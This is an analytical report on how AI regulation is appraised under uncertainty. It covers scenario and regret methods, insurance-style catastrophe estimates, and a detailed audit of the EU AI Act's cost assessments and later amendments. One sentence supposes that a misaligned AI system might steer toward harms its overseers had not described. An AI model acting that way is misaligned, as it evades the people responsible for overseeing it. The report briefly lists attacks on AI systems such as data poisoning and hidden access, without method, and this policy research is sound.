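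The office did not publish its 2023 scenarios until April 2025, and it had to replace them 14 months later. Take-Off, in the new set, scores 1 out of 5 for safety, while the closest scenario in the old set scored 4. A scenario set therefore needs its own review date, or an assessment that uses it can be based on an outdated view of AI.

Scenarios can also be used to test existing laws. The European Parliamentary Research Service piloted this approach on EU legislation in three fields, including robotics and AI. Researchers looked for signs of flexibility in the laws, assessed how the laws had performed during the Covid-19 pandemic, and then gauged how they would cope with hypothetical high-impact events. Such a test can find a weakness in a law, but it comes too late to influence the original choice between options.

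### What official guidance asks for

The European Commission added foresight to its better regulation guidelines in 2021, according to a briefing for the European Parliament (Anghel, 2024). Its *Better regulation toolbox* has separate chapters on strategic foresight, baselines and uncertainty analysis. Training slides from EIPA, an institute that teaches European officials, list three tasks: considering how the problem may develop over 10 to 20 years, checking whether the objectives will still be relevant, and stress-testing the options.

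In practice, few European Commission impact assessments make substantive use of foresight methods such as scenarios. *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues, 2026) examined 219 of them from 2020 to 2025. Only 66 (30%) mentioned foresight, scenarios or similar methods, and only 15–20% of the 219 used them to shape baselines or options. Some mentions were slight. The assessment on industrial emissions, for example, refers to guidance on horizon scanning that the Commission would write later. In an assessment on vehicle roadworthiness tests, by contrast, foresight contributed to the problem analysis.

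The 2026 edition of HM Treasury's Green Book covers advanced ways to analyse uncertainty and "switching values", the points at which a changed assumption would alter the preferred option. A supplement, the UK government's *Accounting for the effects of climate change*, covers sensitivity tests and real options for that subject. *The Futures Toolkit*, also from the UK government, explains how to run scenario exercises and policy stress tests.

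Freeman and Groom's review of the discount rate also created an opportunity to use scenarios by accepting that transformational projects may need broader appraisal. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Shaping the future under uncertainty* welcomes this and argues for scenario analysis and stress tests, but acknowledges that practical, consistent methods are hard to develop. Actuaries already use both tools widely, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026).

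The OECD paper suggests that policymakers consider all four of its scenarios, but it is not appraisal guidance. It is a working paper and does not represent the organisation's official views.

No AI impact assessment appears to have used scenarios to choose between its options. The Commission's assessment of the AI Act was the only one of the 219 to mention the toolbox's chapter on research and innovation, which recommends foresight. But Renda and colleagues note that this chapter is not mandatory, and mentioning it does not show that officials compared options across several futures. In Britain, the Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies. This may have changed some decisions, but a published table comparing options across futures would be stronger evidence. *The Futures Toolkit* warns that the effects of such work are hard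 to prove afterwards.

### "Dark Speculation"

A table of futures also needs loss estimates, but there are no records of losses from catastrophes that have not happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose estimating these losses by combining written scenarios with the methods insurance underwriters use to judge and price risks. They divide catastrophes into those that have been observed, those that have only been imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. Nobody can assign a probability to an event in the last group, so the first step is to imagine such events.

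Scenario-based appraisal has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. The US Treasury sends insurers a detailed attack scenario and asks what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. It specifies the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind. Insurers then estimate the property damage, lost business and medical claims, although no such attack has ever happened.

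For AI, Carpenter and colleagues imagine a terrorist who uses a model to design a nerve agent and spreads it in New York subway cars that 5,000 people then ride in. One team would write stories of this kind. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how often each event might happen and how much it would cost, and would also update its estimates for real events. The first team would combine the results, publish them with the story, and start on the next one. The total is

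Expected yearly loss = Σ (λ × ξ), summed over the observed and imagined events

Here λ is the expected number of times the event happens each year and ξ is the average loss each time. If underwriters expect an attack once in 200 years and a loss of $20 billion, the attack adds $100 million to the expected annual loss. Without the exercise, an analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of the attack would, on average, leave out $70 million of that.

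Carpenter and colleagues prove that analysts who do not speculate underestimate the total, but they measure the error against the speculators' own estimate. They assume that the underwriters' mistakes about losses average out to zero, which is doubtful for events with no claims history. If the true figure for an attack is $100 million and the underwriters say $300 million, their estimate is off by $200 million, while someone who ignores the attack is off by only $100 million. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, so it does not address the problem of fat tails.

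Separating writers from underwriters partly guards against exaggerated estimates. Writers have reason to be dramatic, and underwriters who did not invent a story can more easily judge it nearly impossible. If both groups are too anxious, this safeguard fails, and an exaggerated estimate could lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. Carpenter and colleagues accept that a horrifying story does not by itself justify the most restrictive rule. Their model does not include the benefits of AI, so an appraiser would have to add those before comparing options.

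The stories may be more useful than the totals, because a good one shows where somebody could have prevented the disaster. In the subway example, a suspicious request to the model could prompt security agencies to check laboratories for the ingredients. This gives an appraiser some basis for estimating e, the share of the risk that a rule removes. However, attackers can read published stories too, and a misaligned AI system might favour harms that its overseers had not described. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the work private, though outsiders would then find it harder to check.

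### Missing futures, extra options and convenient choices

A scenario set may leave out the future that matters most. Suppose progress is fast but the regulator misses the warning signs, so the triggers never operate. The losses might then be 200 with no rule, 50 with the strict rule and 190 with the rule with triggers. Adding this future raises the largest regret of the rule with triggers from 30 to 140. The strict rule's largest regret stays at 60, so it becomes the better choice.

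Defenders of scenarios can reply that a single forecast leaves out even more. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends specifying the extreme outcomes first and then using scenarios to make them easier to imagine. Robust decision making also helps, because analysts who try to break the rule with triggers would probably soon think of a missed warning. These methods don't guarantee a complete list, so an option that wins by a small margin on the listed futures deserves less confidence than one that still leads after someone adds an unexpected bad future.

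Regret also has a technical weakness, because it depends on which options are included in the comparison. Suppose a ban on new models is added, with losses of 150, 120 and 10 in the original three futures. Its largest regret is 150, so nobody minimising regret would choose it. But it reduces the lowest loss in the fast future from 50 to 10, which raises the largest regret of the rule with triggers to 70. The strict rule stays at 60, so it overtakes the rule with triggers and now comes first.

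The usual defence is that regret should depend on what was possible, so a loss of 80 is a worse mistake if a ban could have kept the loss to 10. That is reasonable only if the government could have adopted the ban. Officials can deal with the problem by listing only feasible options and showing the losses beside the regrets. They can also set a fixed limit on losses. With a limit of 100, the strict rule and the rule with triggers both pass, regardless of which other options are listed.

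The most practical worry is that officials will pick scenarios to suit a decision they have already made. In the invented example this is easy:

| Futures in the assessment | Option with the smallest largest regret |
|---|---|
| Slow, medium and fast | Rule with triggers (30) |
| Slow and medium only | No rule (5) |
| Medium and fast only | Strict fixed rule (15) |

An official who uses a single baseline can still choose one that favours a particular option. Assuming slow progress can justify having no rule, assuming medium progress can justify triggers, and assuming fast progress can justify the strict rule. With several scenarios, readers can at least see which futures are missing and ask why.

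It helps if someone outside the department proposing the rule writes the scenarios before officials draft the options. The British set comes close to this, since one office wrote it for the whole government. Departments could still emphasise the scenarios they like, so an assessment should report results for the full set and explain any omission. A shared set can also be too general to help. In *Looking back on looking forward*, a review for the European Environment Agency, Lempert, Hallsworth and colleagues warn that even well-crafted scenarios can fail to influence policy if their content is irrelevant to the decision. Departments therefore have to add detail about their own field, which gives them some room to steer the result.

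## The European Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act

To assess the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission had to estimate what developers would be spending in 2025. It used a single scenario, in which the AI market grows very fast unless public mistrust holds it back. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) estimates that the duties on high-risk systems would cost €100 million to €500 million, and that checking developers' compliance would cost about €100 million more.

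The Commission's cost estimates came from a study it contracted out to the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated how long complying with each new duty would take and what that time would cost.

Officials compared five options with a baseline of no AI-specific EU law:

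| Option | Who has to comply | Compliance cost in 2025 | Verification cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers who want a voluntary label | €0 to €3 billion | €0 |
| 2 | Developers covered by separate laws for particular uses | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| 3 | Developers and users of high-risk systems | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+ | As option 3, with voluntary codes for everyone else | As option 3, or up to €3 billion if all developers adopt a code | Slightly above €100 million |
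| 4 | Developers and users of all AI systems | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

The Commission chose option 3+.

### How the Commission reached €500 million

The calculation starts by using the Standard Cost Model to estimate the cost of five requirements for an average AI system. The hours of work come from a 2018 reference table by the Normenkontrollrat, the German council that checks the cost of new laws, and the wages come from EU statistics for the information and communication sector.

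| Requirement | Cost per system | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | €2,763 | Developer |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Developer |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Developer |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Developer, unless it does this work anyway |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | User |

These are small amounts of work. At an illustrative wage of €40 an hour, €2,763 pays for 69 hours, or less than nine working days for one person to bring a system's training data up to the legal standard.

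From here the European Commission took five steps to the total:

1. The first three requirements add up to €10,780, which officials rounded to about €10,000. They left out robustness and accuracy because a developer has to make sure its product works in any case.
2. They expected developers to do about a third of the remaining work without a law, which cut the cost to €6,000 to €7,000.
3. They assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, and put the cost of complying at 4–5% of that.
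4. They applied this share to the highest forecast of AI investment in the EU in 2025, €65 billion. If the law covered every system, complying would cost about €3 billion.
5. They assumed that at most 5–15% of systems would be high-risk, which gave €100 million to €500 million.

The third step contains an arithmetic error. A cost of €6,000 to €7,000 is 3.5–4.1% of €170,000, not 4–5%, while the unreduced €10,000 is 5.9%. With the correct share, the high-risk total is €115 million to €401 million, which still fits the Commission's rounded estimate.

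More importantly, officials used only the top of the investment forecast, which ran from €30 billion to €65 billion. They described their result as a maximum, but with €30 billion of investment and a 5% share of high-risk systems, the cost falls to €53 million, about half of the published lower limit.

The 5–15% estimate of the high-risk share is the weakest input. Legislators had not yet decided which uses would count as high-risk, and the Commission's only argument for the range was that the category covered exceptional circumstances. An error of a fifth in any other input would change the result little, but moving from 5% to 15% triples it.

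### A count of systems that nobody made

The Standard Cost Model also requires a number of cases, but the Commission had no count of AI systems, so it used monetary values instead. Dividing €65 billion by €170,000 gives its implicit assumption of about 382,000 new systems in 2025, of which 19,000 to 57,000 would be high-risk.

This method works only if firms spend all their AI investment on building new systems of roughly average price. Spending on computers, basic research or maintaining old systems adds no new systems, so the method probably overstates the count. If many systems cost much less than €170,000, it understates the count and therefore the total compliance cost, most of which is fixed for each system.

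The cost estimate for verification also doesn't match the evidence. An outside body would check the documents of some high-risk systems, mainly products' safety components and systems that identify people at a distance in public places. The European Commission expected this to take one to two and a half days and cost €3,000 to €7,500, which implies a rate of €3,000 a day. Yet it put the cost of auditing a developer's quality management at €1,000 to €2,000 a day.

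Officials compared these costs with those of other product checks to show that they were modest. A conformity assessment costs about €25,000 for a laptop and averages €275,000 under the EU's machinery rules, while French and Dutch cybersecurity certificates cost €25,000 to €40,000. The comparison could just as easily be evidence against the estimate, because it is hard to see why checking an AI system that identifies faces in a railway station should cost less than a third as much as checking a laptop.

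The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, offers a comparison. In a survey the Commission cites, 40% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on complying in the first year, and 16% had spent more than €50,000. Another report found that an average organisation spent 2,000 to 4,000 hours in meetings to prepare. As officials pointed out, these costs are for a whole firm rather than one product. But they are what firms reported spending, while the €6,000 to €7,000 for a product under the AI Act is a forecast.

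### Costs outside the total

The published total covers only developers' costs. A company that uses a high-risk system, such as an employer that screens job applicants with one, may also need somebody to oversee it. The Commission estimated that this oversight would cost €5,000 to €8,000 a year, about a tenth of a full-time job. It excluded this cost from the total because users bear it and the amount depends on how they use the system.

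If each of the 19,000 to 57,000 high-risk systems had one user, the excluded oversight, at €7,764 per user, would cost roughly €150 million to €450 million a year, more than the corrected cost to developers. With ten users per system, the cost would be €1.5 billion to €4.5 billion. Because oversight recurs every year, the annual total would grow as systems from earlier years stay in use.

The €10,780 also excludes the cost of setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures by which a firm plans, tests and corrects its products. The European Commission wanted every developer of high-risk AI to have one. It reasoned that firms whose products already undergo outside checks have such procedures, and that a seller of face recognition would not risk operating without them. This reasoning hardly applies to a start-up whose software grades exams or scores borrowers, which would check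 its own compliance and might well have no formal procedures.

The Commission estimated the needs of public authorities in staff rather than money. Each member state would need the equivalent of 1 to 25 full-time staff, or 27 to 675 across the 27 countries, with another ten at EU level. For comparison, the Commission noted that data protection authorities usually had 20 to 60 staff in small countries and 150 to 250 in large ones. At the upper estimate, the AI supervisor in Germany or France would therefore be about the size of a small country's data protection authority. The Commission had listed regulators' lack of expertise and resources among the six problems the law was meant to solve.

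### The €31 billion dispute

A few months after the proposal, the press picked up a far larger estimate from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF. The Center reported that the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. The report is advocacy, and in its summary ITIF calls the proposal the world's most restrictive AI regulation. ITIF also warns that the law would drive entrepreneurs abroad and slow the digital economy, but the estimate does not include those losses.

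The researchers whose work the Center had used disputed its result. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) calls it grossly exaggerated for two main reasons. Most duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the supporting study assumed were 10% of the total, and the 17% figure is for a firm that does none of the required work already.

Both numbers can be reproduced from the Commission's tables. The five requirements together cost €29,277, which is 17% of €170,000. The higher of two market forecasts totals €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €30.9 billion. CEPS suspected that the Center had multiplied the 17% by the €182 billion. The table below shows the steps from €30.9 billion to the Commission's estimate, using €6,500, the midpoint of the Commission's range for one system.

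| Assumption changed | Cost |
|---|---|
| 17% of all AI investment, 2021 to 2025 | €30.9 billion |
| Only 10% of systems are high-risk | €3.1 billion |
| Each system costs €6,500 (3.8% of its price) | €700 million |
| 2025 alone | €250 million |

Over the same five years, the Center's total is about 44 times what the Commission's assumptions give. Most of the difference arises because the Center misread the proposal and applied the duties for high-risk systems to all AI systems.

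The third row is less straightforward than CEPS's explanation suggests. About €15,000 of the €22,800 removed from each system's cost is for work that the Commission expected good developers to do anyway. The other €7,764 is for human oversight, which is left out because users pay for it. Adding it back once for each high-risk system raises the 2025 figure from €250 million to about €560 million.

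The two sides also disagreed about how much of the economy is high-risk. The Center counted whole sectors, including education, health and finance, and arrived at 35% of the economy by value, or €3.4 trillion. CEPS replied that the proposal lists only particular applications within those sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not timetabling programs. CEPS is right about the text, but its own estimate of 10% is an assumption, as it acknowledged, and other researchers could reasonably choose a different share.

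The Center's argument about small firms was stronger. It warned that a small business might pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS answered that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, but that only a firm with no existing system would pay the full amount. It accepted that these costs matter, especially for small firms.

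A firm starting from nothing would spend €193,000 to €330,000 on setting up the system, 30 to 50 times the €6,000 to €7,000 that the Commission used in its test of the effects on small business. That is more than the €174,000 of value that an average small or medium-sized firm produces in a year, according to the same test. If 1,000 firms had to do this, the total would be €193 million to €330 million, about as much as the Commission's central estimate of costs for all developers in 2025.

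An average cost per system therefore combines two very different groups. A medical device maker with established procedures might well comply for a few thousand euros, while a new entrant could face costs high enough to keep it out of the market. The Commission foresaw that some small firms might be discouraged and proposed free advice, test facilities and supervised trials to help them, but said this support would not cover all the added costs.

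### A market forecast without an agreed market

All four parts of an assessment that can go out of date did so here, beginning with the baseline. The European Commission relied on two commercial forecasts, each converted from a world total on the assumption that Europe's share would stay at 22%:

| Forecaster | EU market in 2020 | EU market in 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied Market Research | €3.5 billion | €31.7 billion | 56% |
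| Grand View Research | €10.7 billion | €66.3 billion | 44% |

The two firms' figures for 2025 differed by a factor of two, which is not unusual for forecasts. But their figures for 2020, which was already over, differed by a factor of three, so they must have been measuring different things. A third firm, IDC, expected world AI revenues to double to more than $300 billion by 2024. That implies revenues of about $150 billion at the time, roughly eight times Allied's world figure for 2020.

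Checking the €65 billion against what Europe spent in 2025 therefore requires first deciding which market the figure covered. The forecast could look far too high or far too low, depending on whether "AI investment" includes chips, data centres, ordinary software with an AI feature, or only the building of new systems.

The Commission's forecast of AI adoption also depended on how current use was measured. Its survey of 9,640 companies in 30 European countries found that 42% used at least one AI technology and another 18% planned to within two years. Officials concluded that more than half of EU businesses would probably be using AI by then. In the same year, ITIF noted that the EU's target of 75% by 2030 could mean a tenfold increase, which implies that only about 7.5% of firms were using AI. From that lower figure, adoption would have had to grow almost sevenfold in two years to meet the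 Commission's forecast, compared with a modest rise from the survey's 42%.

The high-risk duties did not yet apply in 2025, so the law did not require developers to spend anything on them that year. If Grand View's growth rate continued for three more years, the same method would give a cost of roughly €380 million to €1.1 billion in 2028. The published range would then be too low even if every other assumption held.

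The Commission knew that market forecasts can fail, and cited one from March 2020 that predicted face recognition sales would grow by 14.5% a year. By June, after complaints of discrimination, IBM had left the business and Amazon and Microsoft had stopped selling it to the police. Officials used this to argue that without regulation a backlash could shrink the market. They considered only surprises that would reduce sales, and the baseline includes no scenario in which AI itself becomes a different kind of product.

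### Rule-based systems and single purposes

The definition of AI has lasted fairly well. The European Commission adopted the OECD's wording, which describes what a system does rather than how it works, because a definition tied to one technique could soon be outdated. Officials also added "content" to the list of things an AI system produces, to cover faked images and recordings. This addition also covers models that write text.

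The definition of high-risk has lasted less well, because it depends on what a system is for. Officials drew up the list of high-risk uses by starting from an international catalogue of 132 use cases and judging how likely and how severe the harm from each would be. Developers would then certify each high-risk system for a specific intended purpose. This suits a program that ranks job applicants, but a large language model can also write software and answer medical questions, and its developer may not know which of these uses a customer intends.

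Neither the chapter on the problem nor the description of the baseline mentions language models or general-purpose AI systems. Officials came closest when they warned that attackers could corrupt a chatbot's training data and make it disclose sensitive information. They also noted that advanced models have billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), but used this to argue that European firms need a large single market. They proposed that chatbots should identify themselves to users, as a light duty for systems outside the high-risk group. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after the assessment was finished.

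A footnote partly explains this: "For now, the majority of AI systems are rule-based," meaning that programmers write the rules the system follows. A developer can document such a system largely by describing its rules. If a system learns from data, the developer has to run tests to find out what it does, which takes longer. The officials recognised in the main text that recent progress had come mostly from learning systems, so they knew the direction of change.

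### The price of one more system

The cost per case was based on the European Commission's view that many AI applications were built for one customer with that customer's data, and that most small firms would produce one or at most two a year. Under these assumptions, each new application would need its own data checks and documents.

Two changes since 2021 affect the assessment's cost estimate in opposite ways. If one developer sells the same product to a thousand customers, it complies once and spreads the cost, which lowers developers' total costs. But each customer may have to pay for oversight. This raises users' costs, which the estimate leaves out.

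Cheaper development would raise developers' total compliance costs. If AI tools cut the cost of building an application from €170,000 to €17,000 and investment stayed at €65 billion, there would be 3.8 million new systems instead of 382,000. At €6,500 per high-risk system, compliance would cost €1.2 billion to €3.7 billion in total and equal 38% of each system's development cost. AI may also reduce the hours needed for compliance, but the total would stay at the Commission's estimate only if those hours fell as fast as development costs.

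The estimate of €2,763 for data assumes that a developer can inspect its training data. Many firms now build on a model that another company has trained, and they usually cannot inspect the data behind it. The assessment's environment chapter already hinted at this problem in 2021, when it described the costs of retraining as "enormous and rapidly increasing". That description is hard to reconcile with an average price of €170,000 for a complete system.

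The cost estimate also assumed that detailed European technical standards would be ready when the duties began, so developers would not have to work out alone how to meet each requirement. The Commission expected a large set of standards within three to four years, by about April 2025. Developers who have to comply without them would need more legal and technical advice than the estimate includes.

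### Attacks on AI, but not by AI

The European Commission's assessment lists many harms, most of them still relevant. They include biased hiring and credit scoring, mass surveillance, manipulation of children, medical misdiagnoses, and robots that injure workers in situations their designers did not foresee. The assessment bases much of the list on real cases, including a Dutch welfare-fraud system that a court found opaque and too intrusive, and a British visa algorithm that the government withdrew after complaints of discrimination.

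On security, officials listed four ways to attack an AI system: feeding it misleading inputs, corrupting its training data, copying it, and building in hidden access. The chapter does not consider attacks by AI, although models have since carried out attacks in AISI's cyber ranges. It also does not consider catastrophes of the kind discussed in the theory of fat tails. Leaving these out was defensible in 2021 for a law about product safety and fundamental rights, but as a result the assessment offers no figure or argument for judging rules aimed at the largest risks.

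### Benefits in plus signs

The European Commission put a monetary value on almost none of the benefits it weighed against these costs. Instead, it scored each option on safety and rights, legal certainty, enforcement and the single market, from "0" (the same as the baseline) to "+++" (much better). It explained the scores in words, saying for example that more trust in AI would lead people and firms to use more of it, while the cost of complying would make some projects less attractive. It said the effect on innovation would depend on the balance between the two, but did not estimate that effect.

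The assessment cites a study by the European Parliament's research service, which estimated that a common EU framework on AI ethics would add €294.9 billion to GDP and create 4.6 million jobs by 2030. That study compared a common framework with separate national ones and did not examine the option the Commission chose. The assessment also cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add €2.7 trillion to economic output by 2030, but this forecast does not estimate the effect of a law on AI.

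The missing benefits have a limited effect on the choice between options 3 and 4. Both options impose the same duties on each system they cover, so an error in the hours, wages or market size changes both cost totals in the same proportion. Option 4 scored better on safety and enforcement but ranked lower overall because it would cover every system, including the large majority with little or no risk, at several times the cost. As long as high-risk systems are a small minority, most of the mistakes described above would not change that ranking.

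The comparison with having no law is much less secure, because it depends on whether the Act's benefits exceed its costs. A break-even analysis would have helped. At the top of the Commission's range, compliance and verification together cost €600 million a year, or about €1.30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. Adding human oversight for ten users of each high-risk system raises this to about €11. Preventing €11 of harm per person each year seems possible for a law that covers hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. But the Commission acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it did not estimate how much of that harm the Act would prevent.

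## European AI rules changed without a new assessment

Legislators have twice changed the EU's AI rules in ways the 2021 impact assessment did not cover. During negotiations in 2022 and 2023, they added duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. In 2026, they postponed the duties on high-risk systems and relaxed several others. The Commission did not carry out a new impact assessment for either change.

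### How general-purpose models entered the Act

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Six days later the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, adopted a position that covered general-purpose AI. The Council wanted the Commission to decide how the high-risk requirements should apply to these systems, but only after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment.

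The European Parliament went further in June 2023 with a draft Article 28b, which placed duties directly on developers of "foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data, test the model with independent experts, document it, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Negotiators agreed on a two-level version that December. Developers of general-purpose models must generally document them and summarise their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties have applied since August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, according to Euronews' *EU rules on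 AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

Under a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, Parliament and the Council assess the impact of their own substantial amendments when they consider it appropriate and necessary. Neither appears to have assessed the impact of the chapter on general-purpose AI.

### The Future Society's estimate

The Future Society, a think tank, provided part of the missing assessment shortly before the final talks. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compares the cost of Article 28b compliance with the investment needed to build a model. The analysis used Parliament's draft because that was the strictest version under negotiation.

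| Training operations | Investment | Compliance cost | Compliance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| About 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The compliance cost has three parts:

1. **Internal tests.** Five extra staff work for three months on San Francisco salaries, which costs €362,500 for the smallest model. Each tenfold increase in training operations makes the work a third longer.
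2. **External tests.** Outside experts charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month, over one to three months. The developer also pays a flat fee of €30,000 and assigns staff to help. The smallest model has a 10% chance of failing and needing a second round, and the largest has a 90% chance.
3. **Documents and quality management.** These cost €360,000 for a model of any size. Most of that is the Commission's upper estimate of €330,000 for setting up a quality management system.

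The percentages look small partly because The Future Society included the full purchase price of the chips in the total cost, even though a developer can reuse them for later models. If only a tenth of the hardware cost were attributed to GPT-4, compliance would make up 1.2% of the total instead of 0.22%, which is still low.

More seriously, the estimate includes the price of a second evaluation after a failed test but omits the cost of the time needed to fix the model. At an interest rate of 10%, each month of delay on a €234 million investment costs about €2 million, twice the estimated cost of compliance.

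The calculation also stops at 10²⁴ operations, although Article 28b applied to foundation models of any size. For a start-up that spent €5 million training one, even the lowest compliance cost in the table would add about 16%. The final law avoids much of this problem by requiring the most demanding tests only for models with systemic risk.

### Why 10²⁵, and how it has held up

Negotiators wanted a measure they could apply before a model went on sale. The Future Society considered the number of computing operations used in training a practical early indicator of risk because it is hard to predict what a model will do or how people will use it. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it plans to use, but testers can measure a model's skills only once it exists.

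The number was harder to agree on, and in December 2023 proposals still ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, a factor of 100,000. The Future Society counted ten commercial models above 10²⁴, two above 10²⁵ (one of them unconfirmed) and none above 10²⁶. It recommended stricter binding duties starting at 10²⁴.

When the negotiators reached their deal, the Commission explained that the 10²⁵ threshold covered the most advanced models at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The negotiators therefore seem to have chosen the threshold based on which models it would cover. In an impact assessment, officials would also have had to compare how much harm each possible threshold might prevent.

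By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ floating-point operations. GPT-4 was no longer among the best by then, so a threshold meant for the most advanced models had begun to cover ordinary ones too.

The threshold can also miss capable models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same skill from fewer training operations. If the number needed fell by two thirds a year, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 would need only about 4 × 10²³ three years later. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold individually. It can also change the threshold without a new law, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps that power in the Act.

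The larger number of models only slightly weakens the case for the duties. At €0.98 million per model, the duties would cost about €29 million for 30 models. If they removed only 1% of the risk of a €1 trillion loss, they would break even when the probability of that loss was about 0.3%, ignoring discounting and the cost of delays. An impact assessment might well have supported the duties. It would have been more useful for choosing the threshold and for estimating how much risk the tests remove, which The Future Society did not try to do.

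Developers of these models also lack official technical standards. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any and had instead pointed developers to a code of practice, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Following the code does not give developers the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

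The lack of technical standards caused more trouble for high-risk systems, whose developers faced a deadline of 2 August 2026. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Many member states were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to postpone the high-risk duties and amend many other parts of the AI Act. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) reports that the Commission did no impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature".

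It did publish a shorter analysis. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates these yearly savings:

| Proposed change | Saving per year | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| End firms' AI literacy duty | €222.75 million | 222,750 firms × €1,000 |
| Postpone high-risk duties until standards are ready | €68 million to €204 million | 34% of €200 million to €600 million |
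| Give mid-sized firms some of small firms' privileges | €2.5 million | 1,250 firms × €2,000 |
| End registration of systems exempted from the high-risk group | €0.15 million | 1,485 firms × €100 |
| Move some supervision to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million | 62 staff × €60,000 |

Businesses would receive the first four savings, up to €429.5 million a year after rounding. The last would go to national authorities.

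**AI literacy.** Since February 2025, firms that supply or use AI had been required to ensure their staff understood it well enough. Negotiators had added this duty to the Act, so the 2021 assessment did not estimate its cost. For the omnibus, officials surveyed companies that had promised to comply with parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. Of those that answered the question about literacy costs, 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and 17% at up to €50,000.

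Officials reasoned that the average would be much lower, because large companies were overrepresented and many firms train their staff anyway. They settled on €1,000 without a calculation. At €300 per firm, the saving would be €67 million, and at €3,000 it would be €668 million.

The figure for the number of firms is better supported. It is based on a Eurostat finding that 13.5% of EU firms with at least ten employees use AI, far below the Commission's 2021 forecast of more than half.

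Legislators then kept a weaker version of the duty. Under the European Union regulation, firms must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. More than half of the headline saving therefore came from a change that legislators did not adopt.

**Postponing the high-risk duties.** The 34% comes from the same survey. Of the respondents, 20% expected compliance to cost over 80% more without standards, 13% expected 50–80% more, 27% expected 20–50% more and 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% only if the first group is counted as 80%, the next two at the midpoints of their ranges and those who gave no figure as zero. If those who gave no figure were excluded, the average would be 57% and the saving would be €113 million to €340 million.

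Officials applied the percentage to the 2021 cost estimates. Yet the European Commission acknowledges in the same paper that reliable calculations of compliance costs did not exist, because most of the Act did not yet apply. It adds that firms could pay more than it had estimated in 2021 because the standards were missing and negotiators had added duties.

The paper does not estimate the value of what people would lose through the delay. Officials accepted that protection of fundamental rights might come later, but considered this proportionate. Their own figures were enough for a break-even calculation. At the top of the range, complying without standards would cost €804 million a year, or about €1.80 per EU resident. If the high-risk rules would prevent more harm than that each year, the harm from postponing them exceeds the savings. The threshold would be somewhat higher if firms had to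 redo their work once the standards appeared.

Developers can exempt a system from the high-risk group if, for example, it performs only a narrow preparatory task, but they must then register it in a public EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this step, which it expected to take two and a half hours at €40 an hour. Abolishing it would have saved a total of €148,500 a year. The register is a check on developers' own judgement, and civil society groups and the EU's data protection authorities objected because it lets outsiders see which systems companies have exempted. Legislators kept the requirement and shortened the form.

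### The law in force since July 2026

The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed starting earlier if the standards were ready, with these dates as the latest start. Legislators preferred fixed dates, which are easier for firms to plan around but delay the duties even if the standards are ready early.

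By October only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that the duties for general-purpose models were not postponed.

Legislators also added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It was not in the Commission's proposal, so the staff paper did not assess it.

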